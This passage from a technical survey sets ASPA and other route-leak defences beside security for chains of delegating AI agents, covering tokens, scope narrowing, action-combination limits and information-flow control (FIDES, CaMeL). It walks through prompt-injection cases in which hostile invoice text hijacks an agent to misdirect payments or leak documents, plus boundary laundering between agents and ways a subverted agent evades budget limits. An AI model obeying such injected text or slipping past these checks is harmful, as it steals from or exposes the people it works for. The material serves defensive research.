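In the second row, the attacker adds the victim's real provider to make the path more plausible. APNIC (2026) notes that this also makes the path longer, so fewer networks will choose it. In the third row, the attacker is a provider and deceives its own customer. The climb and the descent cover one network each, so a two-network path passes the check whatever the lists contain. The path looks like an ordinary link between peers, and ASPA lists don't include peers.

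Zhang and Herdes, in *ASPA*, call such cases rare. Azimov and colleagues consider them unrealistic, because a provider normally has a contract with its customer, who could sue or leave. This is reasonable for a provider that might choose to cheat, but it doesn't cover one whose routers a hacker controls. BGPsec would detect this forgery but accepts the hairpin, which ASPA would detect.

### Routes marked "only to customer"

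ASPA can't stop a network from starting a leak, because it checks incoming routes, not outgoing ones. RFC 9234, a 2022 standard, addresses outgoing routes. When two routers connect, each declares its network's role in the relationship, such as customer, provider or peer. If the roles are incompatible, for instance if both are providers, the routers reject the connection.

The roles then control a mark called "only to customer" (OTC). A network adds the mark, with its own AS number, when it sends a route to a customer or peer. Any network that holds a marked route may pass it only to customers. In the hairpin example, AS 64497 marks the route it sends to AS 64498. The router at AS 64498 then does not send it to AS 64499, even if its export rules contain a mistake. If that router is too old to support the mark but still forwards it, AS 64499 receives a marked route from a customer and rejects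 it.

The OTC mark is unsigned. Morris, Herzberg and colleagues note in *BGP-iSec* that a malicious network can therefore remove it and leak the route anyway, or add a false mark to cut off another network unobtrusively. They regard OTC as a defence against accidental leaks and expect ASPA to stop some deliberate ones as well.

### Estimated benefits and current use

Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which ASPA, deployed by strategically placed networks, cuts the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. For OTC and a similar mark, they give a figure of over 98% of leaks that spread across several networks, if large, well-connected networks adopt them. Both figures are projections for favourable deployments. Smaller deployments can still help. If two providers both publish lists and check paths, each will detect any of the other's routes that a shared customer leaks to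 it.

ASPA deployment has only just begun. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, enabled ASPA in its main tool on 26 November 2025, and its members had created over 1,000 lists by May 2026 (Bruijnzeels, *Six Months of ASPA*, 2026). Early in 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published a list (APNIC, *RPKI's 2025 year in review*, 2026). Servillo and colleagues later counted 1,314 lists, which would be about 1.6% of networks. By July, three of the five regional registries accepted ASPA lists, and APNIC expected all five to do so by the end of 2026. Few networks yet use the lists to check routes. As of August, the specification by Azimov and colleagues was not yet a standard. The working group had agreed on the text but had not sent it for final review.

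The software seems to work. In *Comparative Analysis of ASPA Implementations*, Rigler and Claessens (2026) fed about 762,000 address blocks to two open-source routers, BIRD and OpenBGPD, which gave consistent results. The extra processing was comparable to that of route origin validation. But both routers rejected 25% of the routes when set to treat the sender as a customer. That setting allows no descent in the path, so an operator who chooses it for a provider will lose many legitimate routes. The roles declared under RFC 9234 can prevent this mistake by selecting the right setting automatically.

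### Authorised misuse

The counterpart of a route leak in a delegation chain is authorised misuse, a harmful action within the scope of the grant. Case 2, the payment of 4,900 dollars to a supplier who is owed nothing, passes every check on the grant and the path. Everyone at the firm would assume that it should pay only what it owes, but nobody wrote that rule into the grant. The payment system is therefore in the same position as Kent and Chi's outside observer, and can't tell the theft from a decision the invoice agent was entitled to make.

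Norm Hardy described an early example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer asked the compiler to save debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

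The permission checks had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, but no way to specify which to use for each file. Hardy proposed that the customer pass the compiler permission to write to the file along with the file's name. The compiler would then have tried to write the debugging output with the customer's authority, and the operating system would have blocked it.

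The invoice agent also acts on one party's request with another's authority, since it uses Alice's authority to pay whoever outsiders' documents name. But Hardy's remedy works less well here. The compiler's customers never needed to write to the billing file, so checking their own authority would block only the abuse. Neither an honest supplier nor a thief has authority to take money from Alice's firm, so a payment system that required the invoice writer's own authority would pay nobody. The agent's job is to act on outsiders' documents with Alice's authority, so something has to judge which documents it should act on.

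### A list of permitted delegates

Rules about who may receive a task are easier to write down. Jones and colleagues' standard for token exchange includes an optional field for this purpose, called "may_act". It identifies a party that may become the actor for the token's subject. The server could issue the invoice agent a token like this one:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
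  "may_act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

In case 4, the invoice agent tries to pass the task to a stranger. It sends the server its own token and the stranger's credential. The server compares the stranger's identity with the "may_act" field, finds that they differ, and refuses to issue a new token. The same comparison stops the splice in case 5, because the treasury agent isn't the permitted delegate either. This works even if the attacker controls the treasury agent and can sign with its key, whereas a signed path would not stop the splice in that situation.

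This works much as ASPA does. Both check handovers against a signed statement of which ones are proper, without having to establish why a handover took place. In both, the statement must come from somebody other than the offender. ASPA exposed the hairpin through AS 64497's list, and AS 64497 had supplied the route to the leaker. Likewise, the planner or the firm has to choose the invoice agent's permitted delegates. If the invoice agent could choose them, the injected text would make it add the stranger.

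The standard lets a server use the field but doesn't require it to, and the field describes only one party, so a firm that wants to permit several delegates needs its own extension or a policy on the server. The policy could use roles, as RFC 9234 does. For example, it could let an invoice agent hand tasks to any of the firm's payment agents but forbid payment agents from handing tasks to anyone. The check also applies only when an agent asks for a new token. If the invoice agent gives its bearer token to the stranger, the server can't check the handover. Binding the token to a key prevents the stranger from using it, but the invoice agent can still take the stranger's advice and make the requests itself.

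A list of delegates would not prevent case 2. The firm chose the payment agent as a delegate, and the invoice agent gives it the task properly. Even a perfect ASPA for agents would approve every handover leading to the 4,900-dollar payment.

### Where the comparison with routing fails

ASPA is practical because a network has few providers and knows who they are. Zhang and Herdes needed three entries for the network of Cloudflare's London office. *More Leaky Routes* (Huston, 2015) reports that Telekom Malaysia, a large provider that caused a major leak in June 2015, appeared to have 13 providers at the time. Such a list changes only when the network signs or ends a contract, and it applies to every route. But Azimov and colleagues advise networks to list emergency providers in advance, which makes the list broader than the set of providers a network normally uses.

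Each task has a new purpose. Alice would have had to read the invoices herself to list each payee and amount in her grant. A firm with a good purchase-order system may already have such a list, and the payment system could check each payment against it. But if Alice asked her agents to find and book a suitable conference venue, no such list could exist, because choosing the venue is part of the task. Checks on a task's purpose therefore have to work with less information than ASPA does.

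The comparison also fails on what a message can do to its receiver. A router that accepts a leaked route may send traffic to the wrong place, but it still applies its owner's rules to the next route. An announcement can sometimes disrupt the router itself. On 20 May 2025, a network sent out an announcement with a corrupted field, and routers made by Arista reset their connections in response. Servillo and colleagues report more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and disruption at companies including Starlink and Disney. The announcement did not make the routers work for its sender, and Arista later changed its software.

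In a delegation chain, a message that breaks the rules may also hijack the agent that was supposed to catch it. This differs from the hairpin example, where a customer of AS 64499 could catch the leak after AS 64499 had missed it, because accepting a bad route didn't impair any network's checks. The comparison with the list of delegates should therefore be done by ordinary software, such as the authorisation server, which reads the fields of a token and never interprets the text of the task.

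Route leaks also differ from agent attacks in intent. Sriram and colleagues found that leaks most often come from accidental misconfiguration. A network that leaks by accident leaves its own number in the path and doesn't try to evade the filters. An attacker who controls an agent will try to evade them, using whichever permitted delegates and actions remain. The estimates of 96% and 98% for routing therefore can't be used to predict how many attacks a list of delegates would stop.

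In one respect, agents are easier to supervise than networks. Servillo and colleagues stress that ASPA and BGPsec check the announcements that networks exchange, not where the packets actually go. A network can announce a valid path and send the traffic somewhere else. Proposals to check the traffic itself are still experimental. By contrast, an enforcement point in front of the payment system can check the payment itself, including its payee and amount, and refuse it before any money moves. It doesn't have to rely on the agents' records of how the request reached it.

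## Narrowing authority at each hop

Attenuation narrows the scope of authority at each hop, so that no agent receives more than its delegator held. A list of permitted delegates controls only which agents receive a task, not how much authority they receive with it.

Recording the delegation chain doesn't by itself narrow authority at each hop. The nested "act" fields in an OAuth token can show that Alice's task went from the planner to the invoice agent even if the token's scope still covers everything she granted. Muruaga points out that token exchange can represent the chain but doesn't require any system to compute a smaller scope for each hop. An agent may request a narrower token, but Tallam (2026) notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that it may also request and receive one with more scope than an earlier agent in the chain held.

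Designers can enforce attenuation with a token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them, or with a central service that computes each agent's scope.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the best-known token of this sort in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one HMAC code. Suppose that the payment system issues one for Alice's task, and that the planner wants to limit the invoice agent to a single supplier, Northgate Paper. The codes form a chain, in which K is a secret key that only the payment system holds:

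```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "total at most 5,000 dollars")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "pay only Northgate Paper, at most 1,200 dollars")
```

1. The payment system computes s0 from its key and the identifier, then uses s0 as the key for computing s1 from Alice's limit. It gives the planner the identifier, the first caveat and s1, but not s0.
2. The planner writes the second caveat and computes s2, using s1 as the key. It gives the invoice agent the identifier, both caveats and s2, but not s1.
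3. When a payment request arrives, the payment system starts from K and recomputes the whole chain. If the result equals s2, nobody has altered the list of caveats.
4. The payment system then checks the request against every caveat and refuses it if any one fails.

The invoice agent can't remove the planner's caveat, because it would need s1, which it can't compute from s2. It can add a third caveat, because that requires only s2. But adding "at most 9,000 dollars" would have no effect, because the 1,200-dollar limit would still apply.

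The hospital's agent in the test by Donno and colleagues could forge an authorisation record because it held the secret behind the code. With macaroons, no agent holds the secret key K, which prevents this kind of forgery but also means that no agent can check a macaroon. Every system that accepts one must have K or ask a system that does.

Biscuit, a newer format, removes this limitation by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block of permissions together with a fresh public key, and puts the matching private key in the token. To restrict the token, its holder adds a new block containing another fresh public key and signs it with the private key from the token. The holder then replaces that private key with the one that matches the new public key before passing the token on. The recipient can't remove the last block, because it doesn't have the private key that went with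 the shorter token. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token, so the folder, mail and payment systems could all accept one token from Alice's firm without sharing a secret.

Neither format protects against careless handling of the wider token. If the planner leaves its own macaroon in a shared log, the invoice agent can use it instead of the restricted copy. A token also can't track spending across copies. If the invoice agent sends copies of its macaroon to three delegates, each copy permits a payment of 1,200 dollars, so the payment system has to keep one running total for all of them.

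### A service that computes the scope

In Muruaga's model, the agents don't write the restrictions. A service outside the agents computes each scope from two inputs: the delegator's scope and a standing limit that the firm has set for the delegate's role. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. The rule for combining two scopes is:

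S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The service keeps a permission only if both scopes contain it, and keeps a prohibition if either scope contains it. For the invoice agent, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the scope | The planner's scope | Limit for invoice agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Folder, mail, payments | Folder, payments, supplier records | Folder, payments |
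| Actions | Read, send, pay | Read, pay | Read, pay |
| Data | Internal, confidential | Public, internal, confidential | Internal, confidential |
| Prohibited combinations | Read and send | Change bank details and pay | Both |

The invoice agent's role allows access to the supplier records, but the agent doesn't get that access because the planner never had it. It loses access to the mail system because invoice agents don't need it. Applying the limits in a different order, or applying one twice, gives the same result.

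From this rule Muruaga proves a theorem about the blast radius, meaning the set of resources an agent could affect if an attacker took it over. The firm gives every resource r a score, blast(r), from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. Each agent has a ceiling on the total score it may use up. The blast radius of the agent at position i is then:

BR(i) = the resources r in the agent's scope for which blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − consumed(i)

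The theorem is that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1) at every hop, so an agent can never reach a resource that its delegator could not. The proof is by induction. At the first hop, from Alice to the planner, the planner's resources are a subset of Alice's because the service took an intersection. The planner's ceiling is no higher than Alice's and its consumed budget is no lower, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits within the planner's remaining budget therefore also fits within Alice's. The same argument applies from the planner to the invoice agent, and to each hop after that.

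The proof assumes that consumed budget carries down the chain. Suppose the planner has a ceiling of 5,000 dollars, has spent 1,000, and gives the invoice agent a ceiling of 4,500. If the invoice agent's count started at zero, it could spend 4,500 dollars, more than the 4,000 the planner has left. If it inherits the 1,000 already spent, it can spend only 3,500. Delegators have to account for inherited spending when they choose a ceiling, because a ceiling of 1,200 dollars here would leave the invoice agent just 200 to spend.

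The theorem compares each agent's authority with that of the agent above it, but doesn't account for the combined authority of agents working side by side. If the planner had two invoice agents that could each spend 3,500 dollars, both would satisfy the theorem, but together they could spend more than the planner's 4,000. Preventing that requires a single running total of spending for the whole grant.

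The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every hop. Muruaga's suggested default shrinks the budget by multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop. If Alice's ceiling were 1, the planner's would be 0.7, the invoice agent's 0.49 and the payment agent's 0.34. Sending an external email rates 0.78 in Muruaga's illustrative scores, so no agent in the chain could send one. A uniform cut suits chains in which later agents do less sensitive work, but it is a poor fit for Alice's chain because the last agent moves the money.

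*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes another central service, which stores delegations as links in a graph of people, agents and resources. An agent may open a document only if valid links connect it to a person who may open that document, and only while the agent has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation. The service consults the current graph at every request, so if the firm deletes the link from the planner to the invoice agent, the invoice agent and any delegates that depend on that link lose access at the next check. A macaroon would keep working until it expired or the payment system blocked it. But every check depends on the service being available. Speed is a smaller concern. In the largest test, with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, although the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without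 the agent data.

### What narrowing saves Alice's firm

The possible loss depends on what the planner passes on:

| What the invoice agent receives | Most it can misdirect through its own requests | Possible payees |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grant | 5,000 dollars | Any approved supplier |
| 1,200 dollars for Northgate Paper | 1,200 dollars | Northgate Paper |
| Permission to read the invoices | Nothing | None |

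With the middle option, the 4,900-dollar payment in case 2 fails. The attacker can still make the firm pay Northgate Paper 1,200 dollars when it owes less or nothing, but this only helps an attacker who controls Northgate or its bank account. The planner can also withhold permission to send mail, which stops the invoice agent from itself mailing the invoices to an outsider, as in case 3.

As with Alice's own grant, the difficulty is that the right supplier and amount may not be known until an agent reads the invoice. If the planner reads it first, the planner becomes the exposed agent, and it holds the whole grant.

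Separate grants avoid part of this problem. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a developer delegates to a planner, which gives one agent permission to read design documents and another permission to change the code. A hostile document tells the first agent to push the code into production. That agent may accept the instruction, but it has no access to the code repository, so the service rejects any attempt. In Alice's chain, the planner could let the invoice agent read and report, then give the payment agent a grant limited to the exact supplier and amount in the report.

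The invoice agent then can't make payments, but it can still send false reports. If it reports that the firm owes 4,900 dollars to the attacker's accomplice, the planner will issue a narrow grant for exactly that payment. The coding example has the same weakness, because the planner issues both grants and a hijacked reader could falsely report that the code needs changing. Ibrahim and Li claim only that reading a hostile document can't *by itself* cause the push unless the coding agent separately has repository access.

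Their separation also depends on how the firm writes its policy. They prove that any agent the service admits has a session in the right scope and a valid chain back to a person with the necessary permission. They leave the policy's designer to define what counts as a narrower permission. An unconditional delegation link would let the document reader use the developer's rights over the code too, if its session covered the repository.

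Where the firm has purchase orders, they are a safer source for the limits than the invoice agent's report. Without them, the firm could cap each supplier at its largest invoice of the past year and send anything higher to Alice for approval, though an attacker could still steal an amount within the cap. The planner could also start a fresh invoice agent for each document. If ten such agents were each granted 500 dollars for one supplier, the total would still be 5,000, but a single hostile invoice could misdirect only 500, provided the agents shared no memory or messages.

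### A budget ceiling that disappears

AgentROA has its own narrowing rule. At each hop, the list of capabilities cannot grow, the budget ceiling and permitted price class cannot rise, and the required level of service cannot fall. Michalak requires the gateway to reject a hop that breaks any of these limits.

The published algorithm doesn't fully enforce it. The gateway starts with the ceiling from the signed envelope and then works through the hops. At each one, it compares the hop's ceiling with the ceiling it remembers, but only if both exist. It then replaces the remembered ceiling with whatever the hop contains, even if the hop contains no ceiling at all. This is what happens if the planner's record omits the field:

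| Record | Ceiling in the record | Comparison | Ceiling the gateway then remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's envelope | 5,000 dollars | None needed | 5,000 dollars |
| Planner to invoice agent | Omitted | Skipped, as this hop has no ceiling | None |
| Invoice agent to payment agent | 50,000 dollars | Skipped, as there is nothing to compare with | 50,000 dollars |

The algorithm therefore stops an agent from raising a budget ceiling only when the previous hop's record includes one. An honest planner could easily leave it out, because neither the draft's list of fields for a hop nor its worked example includes a budget ceiling. Even if the planner set a $1,200 limit, a subverted invoice agent could erase it by omitting the field from its own record. The agent could remove the required service level the same way, and the algorithm never checks the price class.

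The published algorithm never compares payments with the ceiling, so the gap would matter only if a programmer added that comparison and used the ceiling left at the end of the chain. Even then, a payment system that separately enforced Alice's original limit of 5,000 dollars would refuse any payment above it.

The repair is to treat an omitted ceiling as an inherited one and always keep the lower of the two:

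```
IF ara.delegated_scope.budget_ceiling IS PRESENT THEN
    IF current_budget IS PRESENT THEN
        current_budget = MIN(current_budget,
                             ara.delegated_scope.budget_ceiling)
    ELSE
        current_budget = ara.delegated_scope.budget_ceiling
```

This replaces the line that overwrites the remembered value, and the existing check still rejects any attempt to raise the ceiling. For the service level, the gateway should keep the higher value. Michalak let the draft expire without making this correction. Macaroons avoid the problem because a holder that adds no caveat leaves all the earlier ones in force.

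### How well narrowing contains a hijacked agent

Tallam makes the strongest claim for attenuation, which is that the authority of any agent, even a compromised one, is "bounded by construction". In this design, an agent's effective authority is the intersection of the permissions held at every step of its chain, excluding any that have expired. Each permission has its own expiry time, which a delegator can shorten but not extend. Tallam's test program computed the correct intersection for 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected 5,000 attempts to pass on authority that the delegator lacked. The program simulated the agents, so these results don't show how the design would perform in a real deployment.

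The claim holds for what a hijacked agent can request in its own name, provided that every request passes through the enforcement point. Tallam goes too far in arguing that attenuation also rules out the confused deputy, on the grounds that the deputy can never have more authority than its caller. That reasoning works when the attacker is a member of the chain with few permissions, but someone who writes a hostile invoice is outside the chain. The intersection covers only the permissions of Alice, the planner and the invoice agent. If the planner has passed on the whole grant, all three are allowed to pay suppliers, so the intersection still includes that permission.

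The bound helps more when the systems involved can divide permissions more finely. In Tallam's example, an agent that needs one email thread receives the whole mailbox because the mail connector offers nothing smaller. AgentROA lets a firm authorise every tool on a server with one wildcard, which the gateway expands using the server's own list of tools. If the server's operator adds a tool to that list, the wildcard may cover it without anyone signing a new grant. AgentROA also has no field for a payee, so a planner could name Northgate Paper only in the plain-language task description, which the gateway's algorithm doesn't use.

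Delegators can also pass on too much authority. Tallam describes each step as strictly reducing authority, but the formal rule, like Muruaga's and Michalak's, allows the delegate to receive everything the delegator had. A planner that hands over Alice's whole grant therefore breaks no rule. It also has a practical reason to do so, since a delegate with too little authority fails or has to come back for more, while excess authority does harm only when somebody attacks. The natural result is the broad credential that Dantuluri and Sundi modelled, which every agent passes on unchanged. Muruaga's role limits are a good partial answer because they let the firm remove whole types of action whatever the planner decides. But a standing limit for invoice agents has to allow payments to every supplier the firm might owe, so it can't replace a limit for the particular task.

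Attenuation is weakest when the subverted agent does the narrowing. Suppose the invoice agent holds the whole grant when the hostile text takes effect. It could give the payment agent authority to pay 4,900 dollars to one supplier within the next ten minutes. That grant is narrower than its own in every respect, so a macaroon would permit it, and so would the rules in AgentROA and Tallam's design, where the delegating agent signs each step. An auditor might mistake it for good practice. Muruaga's service prevents the invoice agent from choosing the payment agent's scope, but the invoice agent still chooses which supplier to name in its order.

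The limits that protect the firm must therefore be set above the exposed agent, before it reads anything hostile. These limits don't protect the agents above it. A hijacked planner can misdirect the full 5,000 dollars, no matter how carefully it would have narrowed the invoice agent's grant. The fake error messages that Triedman and colleagues used show how a sub-agent can get an orchestrator to use its wider authority for the attacker's purpose. A firm can reduce that danger by having ordinary software check the invoice agent's report and passing the planner only a supplier number and an amount instead of free text.

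## Limits on combined actions and on the flow of data

In case 3, the invoice agent leaks the invoices by combining two permitted actions, reading and mailing. Even if the planner denies it mail access, it can pass the text to another agent that has that access. A composition limit checks each request against the session's earlier actions and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination. Tallam points out that ordinary policy engines can't do this, because they decide each request independently and keep no record of the session.

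### One history for the whole chain

Muruaga sorts tools into action types, such as "read" and "send externally", and has the firm list the pairs that may not occur in one session. The gateway keeps a single history for every agent working on Alice's task. If the firm forbids reading together with sending externally, case 3 goes like this:

1. The invoice agent asks to read the folder. The gateway allows it and records a read.
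2. The invoice agent passes the text to a mail agent.
3. The mail agent asks to send a message to an outside address. The gateway finds the read in the history and refuses, although the mail agent itself has read nothing.

Delegates inherit every prohibition. The firm can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more steps. An agent might read an invoice, copy it into a new file and send that file to a colleague without completing any forbidden pair of actions. The gateway checks for those three steps in that order, regardless of what happens between them.

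Muruaga proves a soundness theorem for the pairs. Suppose that, for each outcome the firm wants to prevent, the firm's list includes at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. Then no series of admitted requests can produce any of those outcomes. To produce one, the session would have to complete a listed pair, but the gateway would refuse the second action because the first would already be in the history.

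The theorem assumes that the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway decides requests one at a time. If two copies of the gateway handle requests in parallel, one may admit the message before it has a record of the read.

Muruaga lets a session's declared purpose override a forbidden pair of actions if it explicitly authorises both, since otherwise many ordinary tasks would be impossible. Alice's grant covers reading invoices and sending mail. If her declared purpose also covers both, the override can remove the prohibition that protects her, and the invoices leak. If the firm keeps the prohibition, the chain can't write to a supplier about an invoice it has read. The firm could avoid this choice by having ordinary software send suppliers a fixed payment notice, so that no agent needs to send mail.

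### What the tests covered

Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 instances, drawn mostly from three public collections of attacks on agents: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo. The three collections differ a good deal in what they test.

| Test | Instances | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Check whether the rules refuse the attacker's tool | All 544 data thefts refused; 60.4% of 510 other attacks admitted |
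| ASB | 400 | The same check, in ten scenarios | All 200 disruptive attacks refused; 60 of 200 stealthy ones admitted |
| AgentDojo, attacks | 609 | Insert the attack call into a running agent | 18 attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | Let Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the user's task | 8.6 or 13.9 points fewer tasks completed |
| Delegation chains | 99 | Run scenarios with 2 to 8 hops | All gave the expected result |
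| Muruaga's own attacks | 43 | Try to defeat each rule | 23 of 24 attack variants refused; the other 19 were meant to pass |

In the 609 AgentDojo attack cases, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The results therefore don't depend on the model's resistance to injection, which makes the test relevant to an agent that is already subverted. Calls that sent data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the rules, depending on the setting, and in none with them. The rate without the rules was sometimes below 100% because AgentDojo counts an attack only if it has its full effect, and some inserted calls came before the agent had the data they needed.

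Composition limits do little against a single harmful action, such as deleting a file. To stop such actions, Muruaga uses intent binding, which compares each action with a task description that the user's side fixes before the session starts. The description lists the resources and actions the task needs, and any resources that are off limits. Intent binding cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation attacks, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

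Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. The other four deleted files after reading them, a combination missing from the list. The InjecAgent attacks that succeeded were also single actions within the agent's scope, and the successful ASB attacks used two kinds of export tool that Muruaga's classifier had labelled as "write" instead of "send externally". When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. The guarantee can therefore fail badly if the firm overlooks one combination or misclassifies one tool.

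The rules also stopped legitimate work. Muruaga's gateway requires approval for actions that are hard to reverse, far-reaching or sensitive. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all such actions, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those that broke no other rule. In banking, the setting closest to Alice's, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% when all were refused and to 58.8% with the simulated approver.

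The delegation tests used 23 requests that the gateway should admit and 76 that it should refuse, including attempts to widen scope, exhaust budgets and complete a forbidden combination of actions across several hops. In these tests, the gateway followed its rules in chains of up to eight hops. However, the AgentDojo results come from single agents, and no test ran a long chain of live agents with a hijacked one in the middle.

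Muruaga worked alone, wrote the rules for each benchmark with its attacks available, and designed the 43 adversarial tests. The zeros therefore show that a suitable list can stop these known attacks, but not how complete a list a firm would write for attacks it hasn't seen. Other researchers can check the result because the code and data are public. Muruaga also ran a rival system, Progent, with handwritten policies on the available AgentDojo settings, and it too blocked every attack. That suggests that several kinds of well-written policy can pass this benchmark.

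Muruaga's gateway allows, by design, an attack that splits data theft between sessions. An agent reads the data in one session and sends it in the next, when the history is empty again. The invoice agent, which works for both Alice and Bob, could read data under Alice's task and mail it under Bob's.

### Why a check must sometimes look at the content

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits where each agent may send each class of data. Under such a rule, Alice's agents could mail invoice data only to approved suppliers, so the outsider in case 3 would get nothing, but an accomplice on the supplier list still might. The paper proves that this gap is unavoidable for any check that ignores what a message contains and how long it is. If such a check allows a harmless message through a channel the attacker can read, it also allows a message with a secret in place of the original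 text and the same sender, purpose, data class and destination, because nothing it examines has changed.

They tested 26 attacks by agents that mostly stayed within their authority. Their system let three leaks through, all in a workflow where the proper destination was a public code review. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate messages. In a separate test, they added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant, and 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

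The proof allows finer classes of data. If all invoices share one class, any supplier can receive any invoice. If each invoice has its own list of readers, the accomplice can receive only the invoices it wrote. The system must then keep track of those lists as agents copy, summarise and combine the documents.

### Keeping track of where data came from

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with access control, which works as a gate that gives a yes or no at one point. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that uses two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed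 to read both may read it. For two of Alice's suppliers, Northgate Paper and a printer called Harbour Print, the labels would be:

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate's invoice | No | Alice's firm and Northgate |
| Harbour Print's invoice | No | Alice's firm and Harbour Print |
| The firm's purchase orders | Yes | Alice's firm |
| A summary of both invoices | No | Alice's firm |

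FIDES checks the labels before every tool call. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it, which stops case 3 whether the recipient is an outsider or the wrong supplier. It allows actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced them.

That second rule would stop a simple agent from doing its job. Nobody can tell exactly which words in a model's context influenced its output, so the safe course is to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. Once the invoice agent had read one invoice, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and it could never arrange a payment.

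The way out is to separate the component that plans from the one that reads. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues turned it into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For Alice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("417.pdf")
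details = extract(invoice, ["supplier", "amount"])
pay(details.supplier, details.amount)
```

A hostile paragraph in the invoice can make the second model extract the wrong supplier or amount. It can't add a line that mails the folder to a stranger, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and can apply rules before each tool call.

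FIDES uses the same separation more sparingly, hiding a result from the planning model only if showing it would make the context less trusted or more secret. The planner can also ask an isolated model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an invoice is overdue. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a firm might let it affect an action, although the attacker can still choose the answer.

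Labels can also apply to individual parameters. FIDES can require that the recipient of a message come from a trusted source while letting the text contain material from the web. With suitable rules, it stopped every injection in AgentDojo and, with OpenAI's o1 model, completed 16% more tasks than a simple agent that tracked labels without hiding anything. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES controls direct copying of secrets but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent writes to a supplier only when an invoice is disputed, anyone who knows this and sees that a message was sent can infer the dispute without reading it.

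### What happens when one agent instructs another

A chain of agents that each run CaMeL can still be insecure. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an attacker, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first two agents treated the text as data and kept to their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treats its delegator's requests as trusted. As a result, the notification agent planned an extra email to the attacker.

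Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that it can happen in any system that has at least two agents and one untrusted source, if the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool. In such a system, some user request will let untrusted text shape an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents two parts. The planner in Alice's chain might otherwise write the first of these calls, but multi-CaMeL makes it write the second:

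```
payment_agent("Pay this invoice: " + invoice_text)

payment_agent(
    message="Pay the supplier the amount given.",
    variables={"supplier": s, "amount": a})
```

The payment agent's planning model reads the message but never the variables. The software running the program blocks any message that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels on the variables as they pass to the next agent.

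To test this, they split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
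| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The last step, from 0.2% to zero, is about nine attacks out of 4,745, so most of the measured benefit came from protecting each agent separately. However, all nine were cases of boundary laundering, and the attacks were adapted from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who targeted the boundary would probably do better. GPT-5.5's perfect score without protection also suggests that these attacks are too easy for the newest models.

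On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures arose because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If an invoice turns out to be in a foreign currency, for example, the planner can't then add a conversion step.

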